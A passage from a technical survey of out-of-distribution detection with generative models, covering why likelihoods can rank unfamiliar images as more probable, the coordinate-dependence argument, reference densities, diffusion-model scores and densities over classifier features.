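The subtraction improved detection about as much as the discarding did. For the FashionMNIST model, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.268 with the usual bound, 0.593 with L^{>1} and 0.964 with the difference between the two bounds. Photographs needed a larger k. With one layer replaced, a four-layer VAE trained on CIFAR-10 still gave SVHN a better average bound, 10.2 BPD against 17.8 for CIFAR-10. With two layers replaced, CIFAR-10 had the better bound, 54.3 BPD against 64.0 for SVHN. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) studies the related question of how to divide the hidden variables among the layers.

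### The shape of the prior

Flows and VAEs usually assume that latent vectors follow a single Gaussian. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) argued that this prior contributes to the reversal when the data form separate clusters. A flow is a continuous map, so it can't split one connected cloud into two separate ones, and some density remains between them.

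They demonstrated this in two dimensions with a flow trained on two clusters. Its average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training data and −4.87 for a tight group of OOD points that barely overlapped the training data. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the log-likelihood of the OOD points fell to −40.11.

For images, they trained models on two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and assigned each class its own Gaussian in latent space. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE and from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow. The likelihood of the clothing hardly depended on the distance between the Gaussians. Simpler training data did not explain the increase, because the digits averaged only 1,977 under a VAE with an ordinary prior trained on trousers alone, and 1,578 under one trained on sneakers alone.

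In Glow, the prior may have turned a single latent coordinate into a classifier for trousers and sneakers, with digits falling in between. The two Gaussians had a standard deviation of 1 and were centred at −50 and +50 along that coordinate. A digit halfway between them is 50 standard deviations from both, which by a rough calculation adds a log-likelihood penalty of ½ × 50², or 1,250 nats. The measured increase was 1,308.

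This approach requires knowing the clusters in advance, from labels or a clustering algorithm. Even single classes of CIFAR-10 were too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on smaller clusters within two of the classes. The new prior lowered the likelihood of SVHN, but only slightly for Glow. They concluded that the method is hard to apply to complex data.

### Architecture against data

Several experiments found that changing the model, with the datasets held fixed, changes how well a model trained on FashionMNIST detects MNIST:

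| Study | Original model | Changed model | AUROC, original | AUROC, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Glow with convolutional networks | Glow with dense networks | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* | Large masked autoregressive flow | Small masked autoregressive flow | 0.735 | 0.918 |
| *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* | Block neural autoregressive flow, ordinary pixels | Same flow, rotated coordinates | 0.50 | 0.83 |

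Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, which makes relationships between neighbouring pixels easy to learn. The two autoregressive flows in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* transform each value based on those before it, and they use dense networks, which lack this bias toward local relationships.

The experiment with rotated coordinates gives the clearest evidence that the model itself affects AUROC. It represents each image by its coordinates along new perpendicular axes instead of its pixel values. This rotation preserves distances and volumes, so the true density of every image stays the same, and a perfect model would rank the images identically before and after. The change in AUROC must therefore come from how the network learns. Rotation did not always help, and it lowered the small masked flow's AUROC from 0.918 to 0.843.

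The other two comparisons are harder to interpret, because the better detectors were worse density models. The dense Glow needed 4.8 BPD for clothing images, compared with 2.9 for the convolutional one. Among the dense flows, the average log-likelihood of clothing rose from 613 for the small masked flow to 1,749 for the large one and 1,906 for the block flow, while the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.735 and 0.50. Dense networks may detect digits better because they have not learned the local correlations well. The bottleneck of Kirichenko and colleagues is the exception, since it improved detection with no apparent drop in the likelihood of clothing.

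A higher likelihood on test images therefore does not mean that a model is better at detecting out-of-distribution data. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TarFlow, a flow built from transformers that beat the previous best likelihoods by a large margin, but that result alone is no reason to expect TarFlow to be a better detector.

The evidence about architecture is contradictory for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* reports an AUROC of 1.0 for both dense masked flows and a single full-covariance Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Wang and colleagues measured 0.02 with what should be nearly the same Gaussian. Fitting a Gaussian involves no architecture or random starting point, so the difference probably lies in how the two groups prepared the images. The average log-likelihoods in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* were 5,060 for CIFAR-10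 and about −199,000 for SVHN. A mismatch in the scaling or order of the pixels could produce a gap that large, and would also cast doubt on the dense flows' perfect scores.

Wang and colleagues' result fits better with the other evidence, including the reversal that Serrà and colleagues found with PNG file sizes. If it is correct, architecture affects how strongly a network relies on local correlations, but the correlations come from the data.

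## Why a perfect density model cannot define an anomaly (2020–2021)

Researchers had found the reversal in imperfect models, which left open whether Bishop's method would work with a perfect one. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argued that even the exact density of the data gives no guarantee of detecting anomalies. The density assigned to an object depends on the coordinates used to record it, but whether the object is anomalous should not depend on them.

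### The argument from coordinates

The first premise comes from a comparison with classification. A classifier with unlimited data and capacity could learn to recognise cats from pixels or from an encrypted version of the same pixels, because an invertible conversion keeps all the information. Le Lan and Dinh argue that an anomaly detector in ideal conditions should likewise give the same result for every continuous, invertible encoding of an object.

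The second premise is the change-of-variables formula, which flows also use. If f converts x into new coordinates, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The change of coordinates f lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. A rule based only on density can therefore give different results in different coordinates, so it does not meet the standard.

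For example, suppose darts land evenly over a round board of radius 1, and x is a dart's distance from the centre. The density of x is 2x, because a ring of a given width has more area further out. If someone records x⁴ instead, the density is divided by the derivative, 4x³, and becomes 2x/(4x³), or 1/(2x²).

| Recorded quantity | Density for the dart at x = 0.9 | Density for the dart at x = 0.1 |
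|---|---|---|
| x | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 0.62 | 50 |

The dart near the centre looks anomalous in the first row, while the dart near the edge looks anomalous in the last. The middle row uses x², the share of the board's area that lies closer to the centre than the dart, and there no dart is more anomalous than any other. The probability of a dart landing in a given part of the board is the same in every row. About 0.4% of darts land between x = 0.09 and x = 0.11, but in the last row that range is only 0.00008 wide, so the density there is about 50.

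Under mild conditions, Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can choose the new densities almost freely. To give every point x a desired density s(x), replace x with

z = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

With p(t) = 2t, setting s to 1 gives x², and setting it to 1/(2x²) gives x⁴. For data with many dimensions, transforming a single coordinate in this way is enough. Someone could therefore make a detector accept chosen inputs by re-encoding them, without changing the trained model.

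The problem remains even when the overall distribution is fixed. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can leave the whole distribution unchanged and still swap the densities of any two points. The map first makes the density uniform. It then rotates a region around the midpoint of the two points, by half a turn where the points lie and gradually less towards the region's edge, and finally reverses the first step. So even a flow that turned photographs into perfect Gaussian noise could put a given photograph near the centre of the latent space or far from it.

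### Typical sets and minimum-volume sets

The typicality test, which flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods, also depends on the choice of coordinates. It happens to rank the darts in the same order whether the coordinate is x or x⁴. With x², however, every dart has a log-density equal to the average, so the test accepts them all.

In other coordinates, the test flags the wrong darts. Suppose we stretch the interval between x = 0.88 and x = 0.92, where 7.2% of darts land, until its density is 0.1, and rescale the rest so that its density is 1. The average negative log-density is then 0.17 nats. A dart at x = 0.9 differs from that average by 2.14 nats and a dart at x = 0.1 by only 0.17, so the test flags the dart at x = 0.9.

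Statisticians have another way to describe the normal region, the minimum-volume set. It is the smallest region that contains a chosen share β of the probability:

G_β = the set G with the smallest μ(G) such that P(G) ≥ β

Here P is the distribution of the data and μ measures volume. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, note that minimum volume sets are the regions where the density exceeds a threshold, so using them to detect anomalies amounts to Bishop's method with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1 − β.

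Volume depends on coordinates just as density does. For β = 0.95, the smallest set for x contains the darts more than 0.224 from the centre. The smallest set for x⁴ contains the darts within 0.975 of the centre, leaving out those nearest the edge. For x², every set with 95% of the probability has the same volume. The definition therefore needs a choice of reference measure μ, and *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) makes this explicit by assuming that μ is known.

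### Are raw pixels special?

A defender of density thresholds could reject the first premise and declare one coordinate system correct. The premise is demanding enough to rule out nearest-neighbour detectors too, because distances between inputs also change with the coordinates.

Raw pixel values, the obvious candidate for images, reflect many earlier decisions. Le Lan and Dinh point out that manufacturers tuned film and sensors to perform well on the "Shirley card", a standard test portrait, and that dataset builders shrank images in arbitrary ways.

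Even the choice of brightness scale changes an image's density. If brightness v runs from 0 to 1 and a file format stores v² instead, the image's log-density changes by −Σ log(2v), summed over its values. An image with all its values near 0.25 then gains one bit per dimension over an image with all its values near 0.5. In the 2018 experiment, the likelihood advantage of house numbers over photographs was about the same size, 1.075 BPD.

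Such changes also occur in practice. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, brought the problem to particle physics, where researchers search collision data for signs of unknown particles. They used simulated collisions that produce two jets of particles. Physicists often replace the jet masses m₁ and m₂ with their logarithms because the masses span a wide range, and this multiplies the density by m₁m₂. The researchers used a flow to select the 1% of ordinary collisions with the lowest density, and the selections for masses and log-masses agreed on only about 20% of events. Linear changes, such as rescaling every variable to unit variance, are harmless because they multiply all densities by the same constant.

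This form of the argument does not apply to discrete data, because renaming the possible inputs leaves their probabilities unchanged. PixelCNN assigns probabilities rather than densities to images, yet it showed the same reversal as the flows, so dependence on coordinates cannot be the whole cause. The entropy argument still applies to discrete data, and the most probable output can still be unlike nearly all samples.

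Which input is more probable also depends on which inputs count as the same. If a text source produces "colour" 2% of the time, counting both the British and American spellings, and "cat" 1.5% of the time, "colour" is the more probable word. If the two spellings are equally common and the model treats them as different words, each has a probability of 1%, and "cat" is more probable than either. Splitting text into tokens for a language model involves many such choices.

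As an example, Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them spread over a thousand shades close to black. About one pixel in a thousand was white, and one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but density and typicality both pick out the grey ones, because white is as common as any single shade of black. Counting the near-black shades as one colour would make white a thousand times rarer than black, but the grey would still be the rarest, so the eye evidently responds to something other than rarity.

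### No detector works against every alternative

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a limit on any detector that gives each input a single score, even one that uses the exact distribution of the in-distribution data. If different inputs can have the same score, there are OOD distributions that the method detects no better than by guessing. This result also applies to discrete data.

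The proof constructs an OOD distribution by moving probability between inputs that have the same score. In-distribution and OOD data then have the same distribution of scores, so every threshold flags the same fraction of each.

For example, suppose the in-distribution data follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the score is the log-density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. Lily Zhang and colleagues take samples from this Gaussian and move each one to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the centre. The moved samples follow an entirely different distribution, but the log-density detects them with an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Typicality has the same AUROC because it depends only on the log-density.

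Every point on the diagonal is also a possible sample from the original Gaussian, so a detector that sees one point at a time has little evidence for calling it an anomaly. The theorem implies that a detector can be good only relative to some set of anomalies, which its designers should specify. It does not imply that detectors must fail on house numbers. Later theory supports the need for such assumptions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that OOD detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the distributions, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal detector from enough data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) continues this line of work.

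Lily Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice of normal region. The usual justification is that the set is small yet contains nearly all the probability. For the earlier source that emits A three times in four, the 1,820 sequences with twelve As and four Bs have a total probability of 22.5%. Replacing any one of them with the sequence of sixteen As gives a set of the same size with a probability of 23.5%. The new set is better by that criterion, although it excludes an ordinary sequence.

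Followed strictly, that criterion leads to the minimum-volume set, which always includes the most probable inputs. Nearly all samples from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian lie in a shell, but leaving out the shell's hollow middle reduces the volume by only about one part in 10¹²⁰. The typical set is unusual in that its members have nearly equal probabilities, but Lily Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need this property.

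### The case for estimation error

Their own explanation of the reversal is that the models are wrong. They think it reasonable to assume that even infinitely many samples from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would never include a house number. The true density of house numbers would then be zero, and a perfect model would detect them all. On their account, existing models give house numbers high densities by mistake.

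Such a mistake can have little effect on the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data, the usual measure of a model's quality. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million inputs, and 10,000 other inputs are OOD. If a model moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD inputs, each of them has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each in-distribution input. The average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.01 nats, from −13.816 to −13.826. With just 100 OOD inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them more likely than an in-distribution input, and the loss is 0.0001 nats. Moving 1% would make each of them about 101 times as likely.

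This could happen with images if simple ones occupy far less volume than complex ones, which Lily Zhang and colleagues consider plausible. There are many more ways to fill an image with texture than with smooth areas. Kamkari and colleagues use similar arithmetic to describe a high density in a region too small for the model to sample from. Lily Zhang and colleagues go further and call this density an error.

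Test likelihoods cannot rule out such an error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already noted that the entropy of the true image distribution is unknown, so a good average likelihood does not show how much KL divergence remains.

An experiment by Lily Zhang and colleagues gives this some support. They trained a PixelCNN++ with an added penalty that lowered the probability of OOD images, and its likelihood on in-distribution images did not get worse. The architecture can therefore fit the data equally well without the reversal, but ordinary training does not find such solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests and likelihood ratios work by compensating for the error.

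Their argument against overlap between the two kinds of data is less convincing. It relies on two consequences of overlap that they consider implausible for photographs and house numbers. One is that no detector can be perfect, because some inputs could come from either source. The other is that a wrong model can detect better than the right one. To demonstrate this, they treated a Glow pretrained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model fitted worse, with 3.67 BPD against 3.45, but detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

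But the overlap between two distributions can be far too small to notice. Suppose two images differ by 20 brightness levels at each of their 3,072 values, and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one level to every value. The noise could turn either image into any other, so the two distributions overlap everywhere. Yet the best test would mistake one noisy image for the other less than once in 10⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

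### Where the explanations conflict

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe the coordinate and entropy analyses as complementary. The identity for the likelihood gap between two datasets contains KL divergences and entropies. The KL divergences are averages of log-ratios, so they do not change with the coordinates, but the entropies of continuous data do. For example, the entropy of the darts is −0.19 nats for x, 0 for x² and −0.31 for x⁴. The gap therefore depends on the coordinates only through the entropy terms.

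The estimation-error thesis conflicts with both over what the true distribution looks like:

| Source | Assumption about the true densities | Would a perfect model detect the OOD data? |
|---|---|---|
| Le Lan and Dinh | In-distribution density is positive everywhere | Not necessarily, since it depends on the coordinates |
| Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem | Both datasets cover the same region | Not if the OOD data have much lower entropy |
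| Lily Zhang and colleagues | The datasets do not overlap | Yes, because the OOD data have zero density |

Lily Zhang and colleagues reply to Le Lan and Dinh that no change of coordinates can give an input outside the data's range a higher density than one inside it, because a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes all densities positive, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies fall outside the range of normal data.

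With the noise, densities are no longer exactly zero, but they can still be very low. In the example with noise of one brightness level, an image that differs from the original by 20 levels at every value has a density lower by a factor of about e^614,000. If no possible CIFAR-10 photograph comes close to a house number, a perfect model in pixel coordinates would still detect house numbers easily. Estimation error would then be the better explanation for the failure on this pair of datasets, although by the coordinate argument a perfect model would still not succeed on every problem.

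The assumption that the datasets are far apart is plausible, but Lily Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test it. Their argument also gives little practical guidance on which models to trust, since the errors it describes hardly affect test likelihoods. *Resultant* (2024), which proposes a detector based on VAE likelihoods, still calls the cause unresolved and lists both properties of the data and shortcomings of the models as possible causes.

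### Choosing a reference distribution

Despite this disagreement, all three analyses see value in comparing the data's density with a reference density that describes the expected anomalies:

ratio(x) = p_in(x) / p_ref(x)

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, so their ratio does not change. If the reference is the true distribution of the anomalies, this ratio is also the best possible score, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

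Bishop's method already uses a ratio between the density of in-distribution data and a reference density. It replaces the unknown density of OOD data with a constant, which makes the reference uniform. But a distribution that is uniform in one coordinate system may not be uniform in another.

For the darts, a uniform reference has a density of 1 at every x. In terms of x⁴, its density is 0.343 for the dart at x = 0.9 and 250 for the one at x = 0.1. The density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2 in both coordinate systems. When only the density is thresholded, choosing coordinates amounts to choosing a reference. Thresholding the density of x⁴ uses a reference that places 34% of anomalies beyond x = 0.9 and only 0.01% below x = 0.1.

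For pixels, the uniform reference is random noise, so a threshold on pixel density is the optimal test for telling photographs from noise. The 2018 models assigned noise extremely low likelihoods, as this would suggest. Images of house numbers look nothing like noise, so the test is not guaranteed to be optimal for detecting them.

This point predates deep generative models. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) wrote that the reference and the threshold together define what is anomalous, and that many popular methods implicitly assume a uniform reference. They also proved that thresholding the density ratio at ρ is equivalent to classifying points as real data or reference samples when the two are mixed in the proportion 1 to ρ.

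Davenport and colleagues interpreted the reference distribution as a prior belief about anomalies, and a uniform reference as an expression of ignorance. On benchmark datasets with 2 to 20 variables, detectors built with a uniform reference in some cases did nearly as well as classifiers trained on real anomalies. They warned that in high dimensions most uniformly drawn points land too far from the data to be useful. As an alternative, they proposed drawing points from small spheres around the training examples, so that the reference resembles the data more closely.

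A reference can also settle whether to flag the most probable input. Suppose one machine in a hundred jams and emits only As, while the others emit A three times in four. A working machine has about a 1% chance of emitting sixteen As in a row, so such a run is about equally likely to come from a working machine or a jammed one. It is more suspicious than any other sequence of that length, even though it is a working machine's most probable output. If machines never jammed this way, there would be no reason to flag it.

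Usually nobody knows the distribution of the anomalies. In physics, Kasieczka and colleagues tested a method that learns about them from unlabelled data. A classifier compares a sample of ordinary background events with a mixed sample that may contain some unusual ones. If a fraction f of the mixed sample is unusual, with density p_S, and the background has density p_B, the ratio of the two samples' densities is

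(1 − f) + f · p_S(x)/p_B(x)

This rises with p_S/p_B, so the classifier ranks events as the ideal ratio would, without anyone having labelled an unusual event.

They tested it on artificial data in which unusual events made up 10% of the mixed sample. The background was a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the unusual events were shifted by 1 in each dimension. After a change of coordinates that made the background uniform, a flow and an autoencoder could no longer find the unusual events. After another change, x → tanh(x + 2), both ranked them as more normal than the background. The classifier performed equally well in all three coordinate systems. But it needs enough unusual events to learn from, whereas a density model's performance hardly depends on how many there are.

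## Diffusion models and densities over learned features (2020–2026)

In the early 2020s, diffusion models replaced earlier models as the leading image generators. They produce much better pictures than Glow or PixelCNN, but they too can assign higher likelihood to OOD images than to images like their training data. Researchers have therefore tried to detect OOD images from other properties of diffusion models, or have modelled the density of a pretrained network's features instead of pixels.

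### From removing noise to a likelihood

To train a diffusion model, researchers add Gaussian noise ε to an image x₀ and have a network predict the noise from the result:

x_t = α_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε

The noise level t determines the weights α_t and σ_t. At low t the image is nearly intact, and at the highest level, T, almost only noise remains. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

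The prediction errors also give a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x₀) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t · E‖ε̂(x_t, t) − ε‖²

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, w_t is a weight for each noise level, and C hardly depends on the image. The bound is high when the network predicts the noise accurately, which is easier for simple images. For example, in a lightly noised picture of a single colour, every deviation from the average colour must be noise, whereas the blades in a photograph of grass look a little like noise themselves.

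A diffusion model can also give a likelihood without a bound. Its noise predictions define a deterministic path z_t from an image x to a point z_T in the noise, and these paths together form a normalizing flow with many tiny steps. If f is the velocity along the path, then

log p(x) = log p_T(z_T) + ∫₀ᵀ div f(z_t, t) dt

The divergence, div f, is the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart, so the integral replaces the log-determinant of an ordinary flow.

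### Results on the familiar dataset pairs

The flow-matching models of Bomatter and colleagues compute likelihoods along the same kind of path and show the same reversal on SVHN. Subtracting the PNG file size raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.782 for the CIFAR-10 model but lowered it from 0.179 to 0.077 for the CelebA model.

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, measured the prediction error at each noise level. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the average error was lower on house numbers than on photographs at every level. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, the error was lower on digits than on clothing at low noise levels, but higher at high ones. Strong noise hides fine detail, so the network must rely on what it learned about the overall shapes in its training data.

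They built a likelihood ratio from this difference, using one model for both parts:

ratio(x) = L_low(x) − L_all(x)

L_low is the average error at noise levels below a threshold k, and L_all is the average over all levels. A low value of L_low − L_all marks an anomaly. Suppose a clothing image has an average error of 0.30 at low noise levels and 0.14 overall, while a digit has 0.20 and 0.12. The digit's lower overall error gives it the higher likelihood, but its difference is 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the clothing.

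| Training data → OOD data | Error over all levels | Ratio, k = T/2 | Ratio, k = T/5 | Ratio, k = T/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.947 |

The ratio works well for every k in the table, so it needs little tuning on these pairs. For the overall error, which reached an AUROC of 0.941, Goodier and Campbell used absolute instead of squared errors and gave more weight to high noise levels. The score is therefore not a true likelihood bound, and the result is not evidence that diffusion likelihoods avoid the paradox. The 0.941 is also hard to reconcile with their finding that house numbers had lower errors at every noise level, which should give an AUROC below 0.5. Reversing the score's sign would give 0.059, close to what other studies found for likelihoods on this pair.

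The ratio takes a lot of computation. The algorithm runs the network on 300 noisy copies of each image when k = T/2, and on 2,100 copies when k = T/20.

### The most probable images

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. They used ordinary sampling, which adds a little randomness at each denoising step, down to a chosen noise level, and then finished denoising without the added randomness. For Gaussian data, this leads to the most probable image consistent with the noisy image at that level. Real images are not Gaussian, but on CIFAR-10 the result was still more probable than all 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image.

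With models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs, the results depended on the noise level at which the randomness stopped. A high level gave nearly blank images, and a low level gave blurry ones. A moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 photographs of faces to various degrees. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across the original and blurred images, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation of −0.97, so smaller files tended to get higher likelihoods. Heavily blurred copies make up much of this sample, so the correlation among ordinary photographs could be weaker.

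Calculating exact densities for many images is slow because the path takes many steps and the divergence requires second derivatives. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trains a network to output the log-density directly. The network learns to match how the log-density changes with the image, as in an ordinary diffusion model, and also how it changes with the noise level.

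The network has to match how the density changes with noise level because real images form separate clusters with no data between them, and the slopes within each cluster do not show which cluster has the higher density. With enough noise the clusters merge, so the network can compare them by following the density up to that noise level and back down. At the highest noise level, the distribution is almost a known Gaussian, which fixes the overall scale. Training took 120 hours on one graphics card, compared with 32 for a standard diffusion network. However, the trained model scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the standard network needed more than three hours.

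Guth and colleagues used greyscale ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and dense textures had the lowest. Changing the brightness had little effect on the density, but lowering the contrast raised it, as greying had done for Glow. Two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical log-densities, so the higher density of simple images is not due to the particular training sample. But the models shared an architecture, and Guth and colleagues acknowledge that both could be wrong in the same way.

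The densities of ordinary test images differed by a factor of up to 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, a difference of about 32,000 nats in log-density. For a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of only 45 nats. This wide spread helps explain why the typicality test is weak on single photographs. Guth and colleagues also found that high-density images have fewer independent directions of variation around them, which supports the geometric account of Kamkari and colleagues.

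The range is equivalent to 11.4 bits per dimension, more than the 8 bits of raw storage, so part of it probably comes from density spikes narrower than the gap between two adjacent brightness levels.

Two papers from 2026 build on this work. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* extends the training method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. *Shaping Useful Noise* uses an ImageNet density model to assess artificial images for pretraining. It compares the average and spread of their likelihoods with those of real photographs, rather than looking for high likelihoods. Noise-like images have likelihoods that are too low on average, and some other artificial sets have too small a spread.

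### Detectors that do not use the likelihood

In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022), Graham and colleagues add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on clothing should reconstruct a digit badly. They repeat this from several noise levels because weak noise leaves nearly everything intact and strong noise erases even an image like the training data. The measure combines differences in pixels and in features computed by another network.

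Liu and colleagues (2023) cover part of the image and use the diffusion model to fill it in. Their score is the median distance between the features of the completed and original images. In Goodier and Campbell's comparison, this method has an AUROC of 0.992 both for clothing against digits and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where their own ratio had reached 0.964. Both reconstruction methods must run the denoising process separately for each test image, and both rely on features learned by a second network, which may partly explain their success.

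Heng and colleagues (2024) measure how quickly the path from an image to noise changes and how sharply it bends. Their method, DiffPath, uses a single diffusion model without retraining it for each new in-distribution dataset. DiffPath's near-perfect AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CelebA fell to chance level when its developers changed how they resized the images.

DiffPath assumes that a diffusion model maps even unfamiliar images to something close to Gaussian noise, so it uses the path to distinguish them from familiar ones. The latent-space test of Bomatter and colleagues assumes that the end points differ. Both assumptions could be right, because the latent-space test looks for small departures from Gaussian noise, such as repeating patterns.

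*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that casts doubt on both the likelihood bound and reconstruction as ways to detect out-of-distribution images. The model, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, works on a compressed code of each image instead of its pixels. Its noise-prediction error detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. The model often reconstructed the textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. Compressing the images evidently does not remove the problem, perhaps because the code still has to preserve enough detail to recreate the picture.

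### Densities over learned features

A classifier discards much more of the image. Its last hidden layer needs to preserve what separates the classes, so two images that differ only in background or fine texture can have nearly the same features. The mapping from images to these features is therefore not invertible, unlike the changes of coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh considered. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2020 that flows could detect OOD images when trained on such features instead of pixels, and Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about likelihoods in 2025.

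Järve and colleagues tested the idea with a diffusion model trained on features from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that had learned from labelled images in the same in-distribution dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the exact likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100, where the likelihoods of pixel models had mostly scored close to 0.5.

The table shows average AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark. "Near" datasets resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, and "far" ones differ more. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the closest training features.

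| Score computed from ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Density at the end of the path only | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Class-by-class diffusion error | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.809 | 0.857 |

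The diffusion likelihood is competitive on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it is close to chance on near-OOD datasets and worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model was too small or needed longer training. If so, likelihood over features is useful only when the density model fits them well, and no OOD data would be available to reveal a poor fit. Training the diffusion model took about 200 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 1,130 for ImageNet-200 on a graphics card, while fitting the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

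The most stable of the diffusion scores measures how well the diffusion model predicts the noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes, then checks whether one class fits clearly better than the rest. This score is not a density, and it is closer to a classifier's confidence than to Bishop's method.

Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always find a space in which OOD data are uniform, so that thresholding the density is optimal. The coordinate argument makes this plausible, but finding the right space would require knowing the OOD distribution.

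### What the features leave out

Training a classifier does not reward it for learning features that its task does not need. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average relative to their normal variation, had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, and no density fitted to these features could do much better.

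To estimate how much information features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and the OOD images. They call the errors that even this classifier made irreducible. That term is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better, although an ordinary detector has no labelled OOD features to learn from. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes, the AUROC was still more than 5% short of perfect with the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet images.

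Features that do not help detect a particular kind of OOD data can also hurt detection. Li and colleagues kept only the features' main directions of variation, choosing the number of directions that worked best for each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best number for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer would need to know what kind of OOD data to expect before choosing it.

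Larger pretraining sets usually help because the features cover more kinds of content, but they can also inflate benchmark results. For example, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, did unusually well on ImageNet-OOD, but they had already trained on its supposedly unfamiliar classes because its images come from ImageNet-21K.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of feature choice with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures show dogs and every breed of a species is equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density over breeds therefore makes every dog look more anomalous than every cat, while one over species treats dogs and cats alike but cannot detect a new breed of dog.

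Classifier confidence, the usual alternative to a density, can also be unreliable. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the four confidence-based scores accepted, on average, more than 60% of the OOD images. A classifier can also have low confidence in an ordinary image because it shows several objects. When the researchers compared only these multi-object images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

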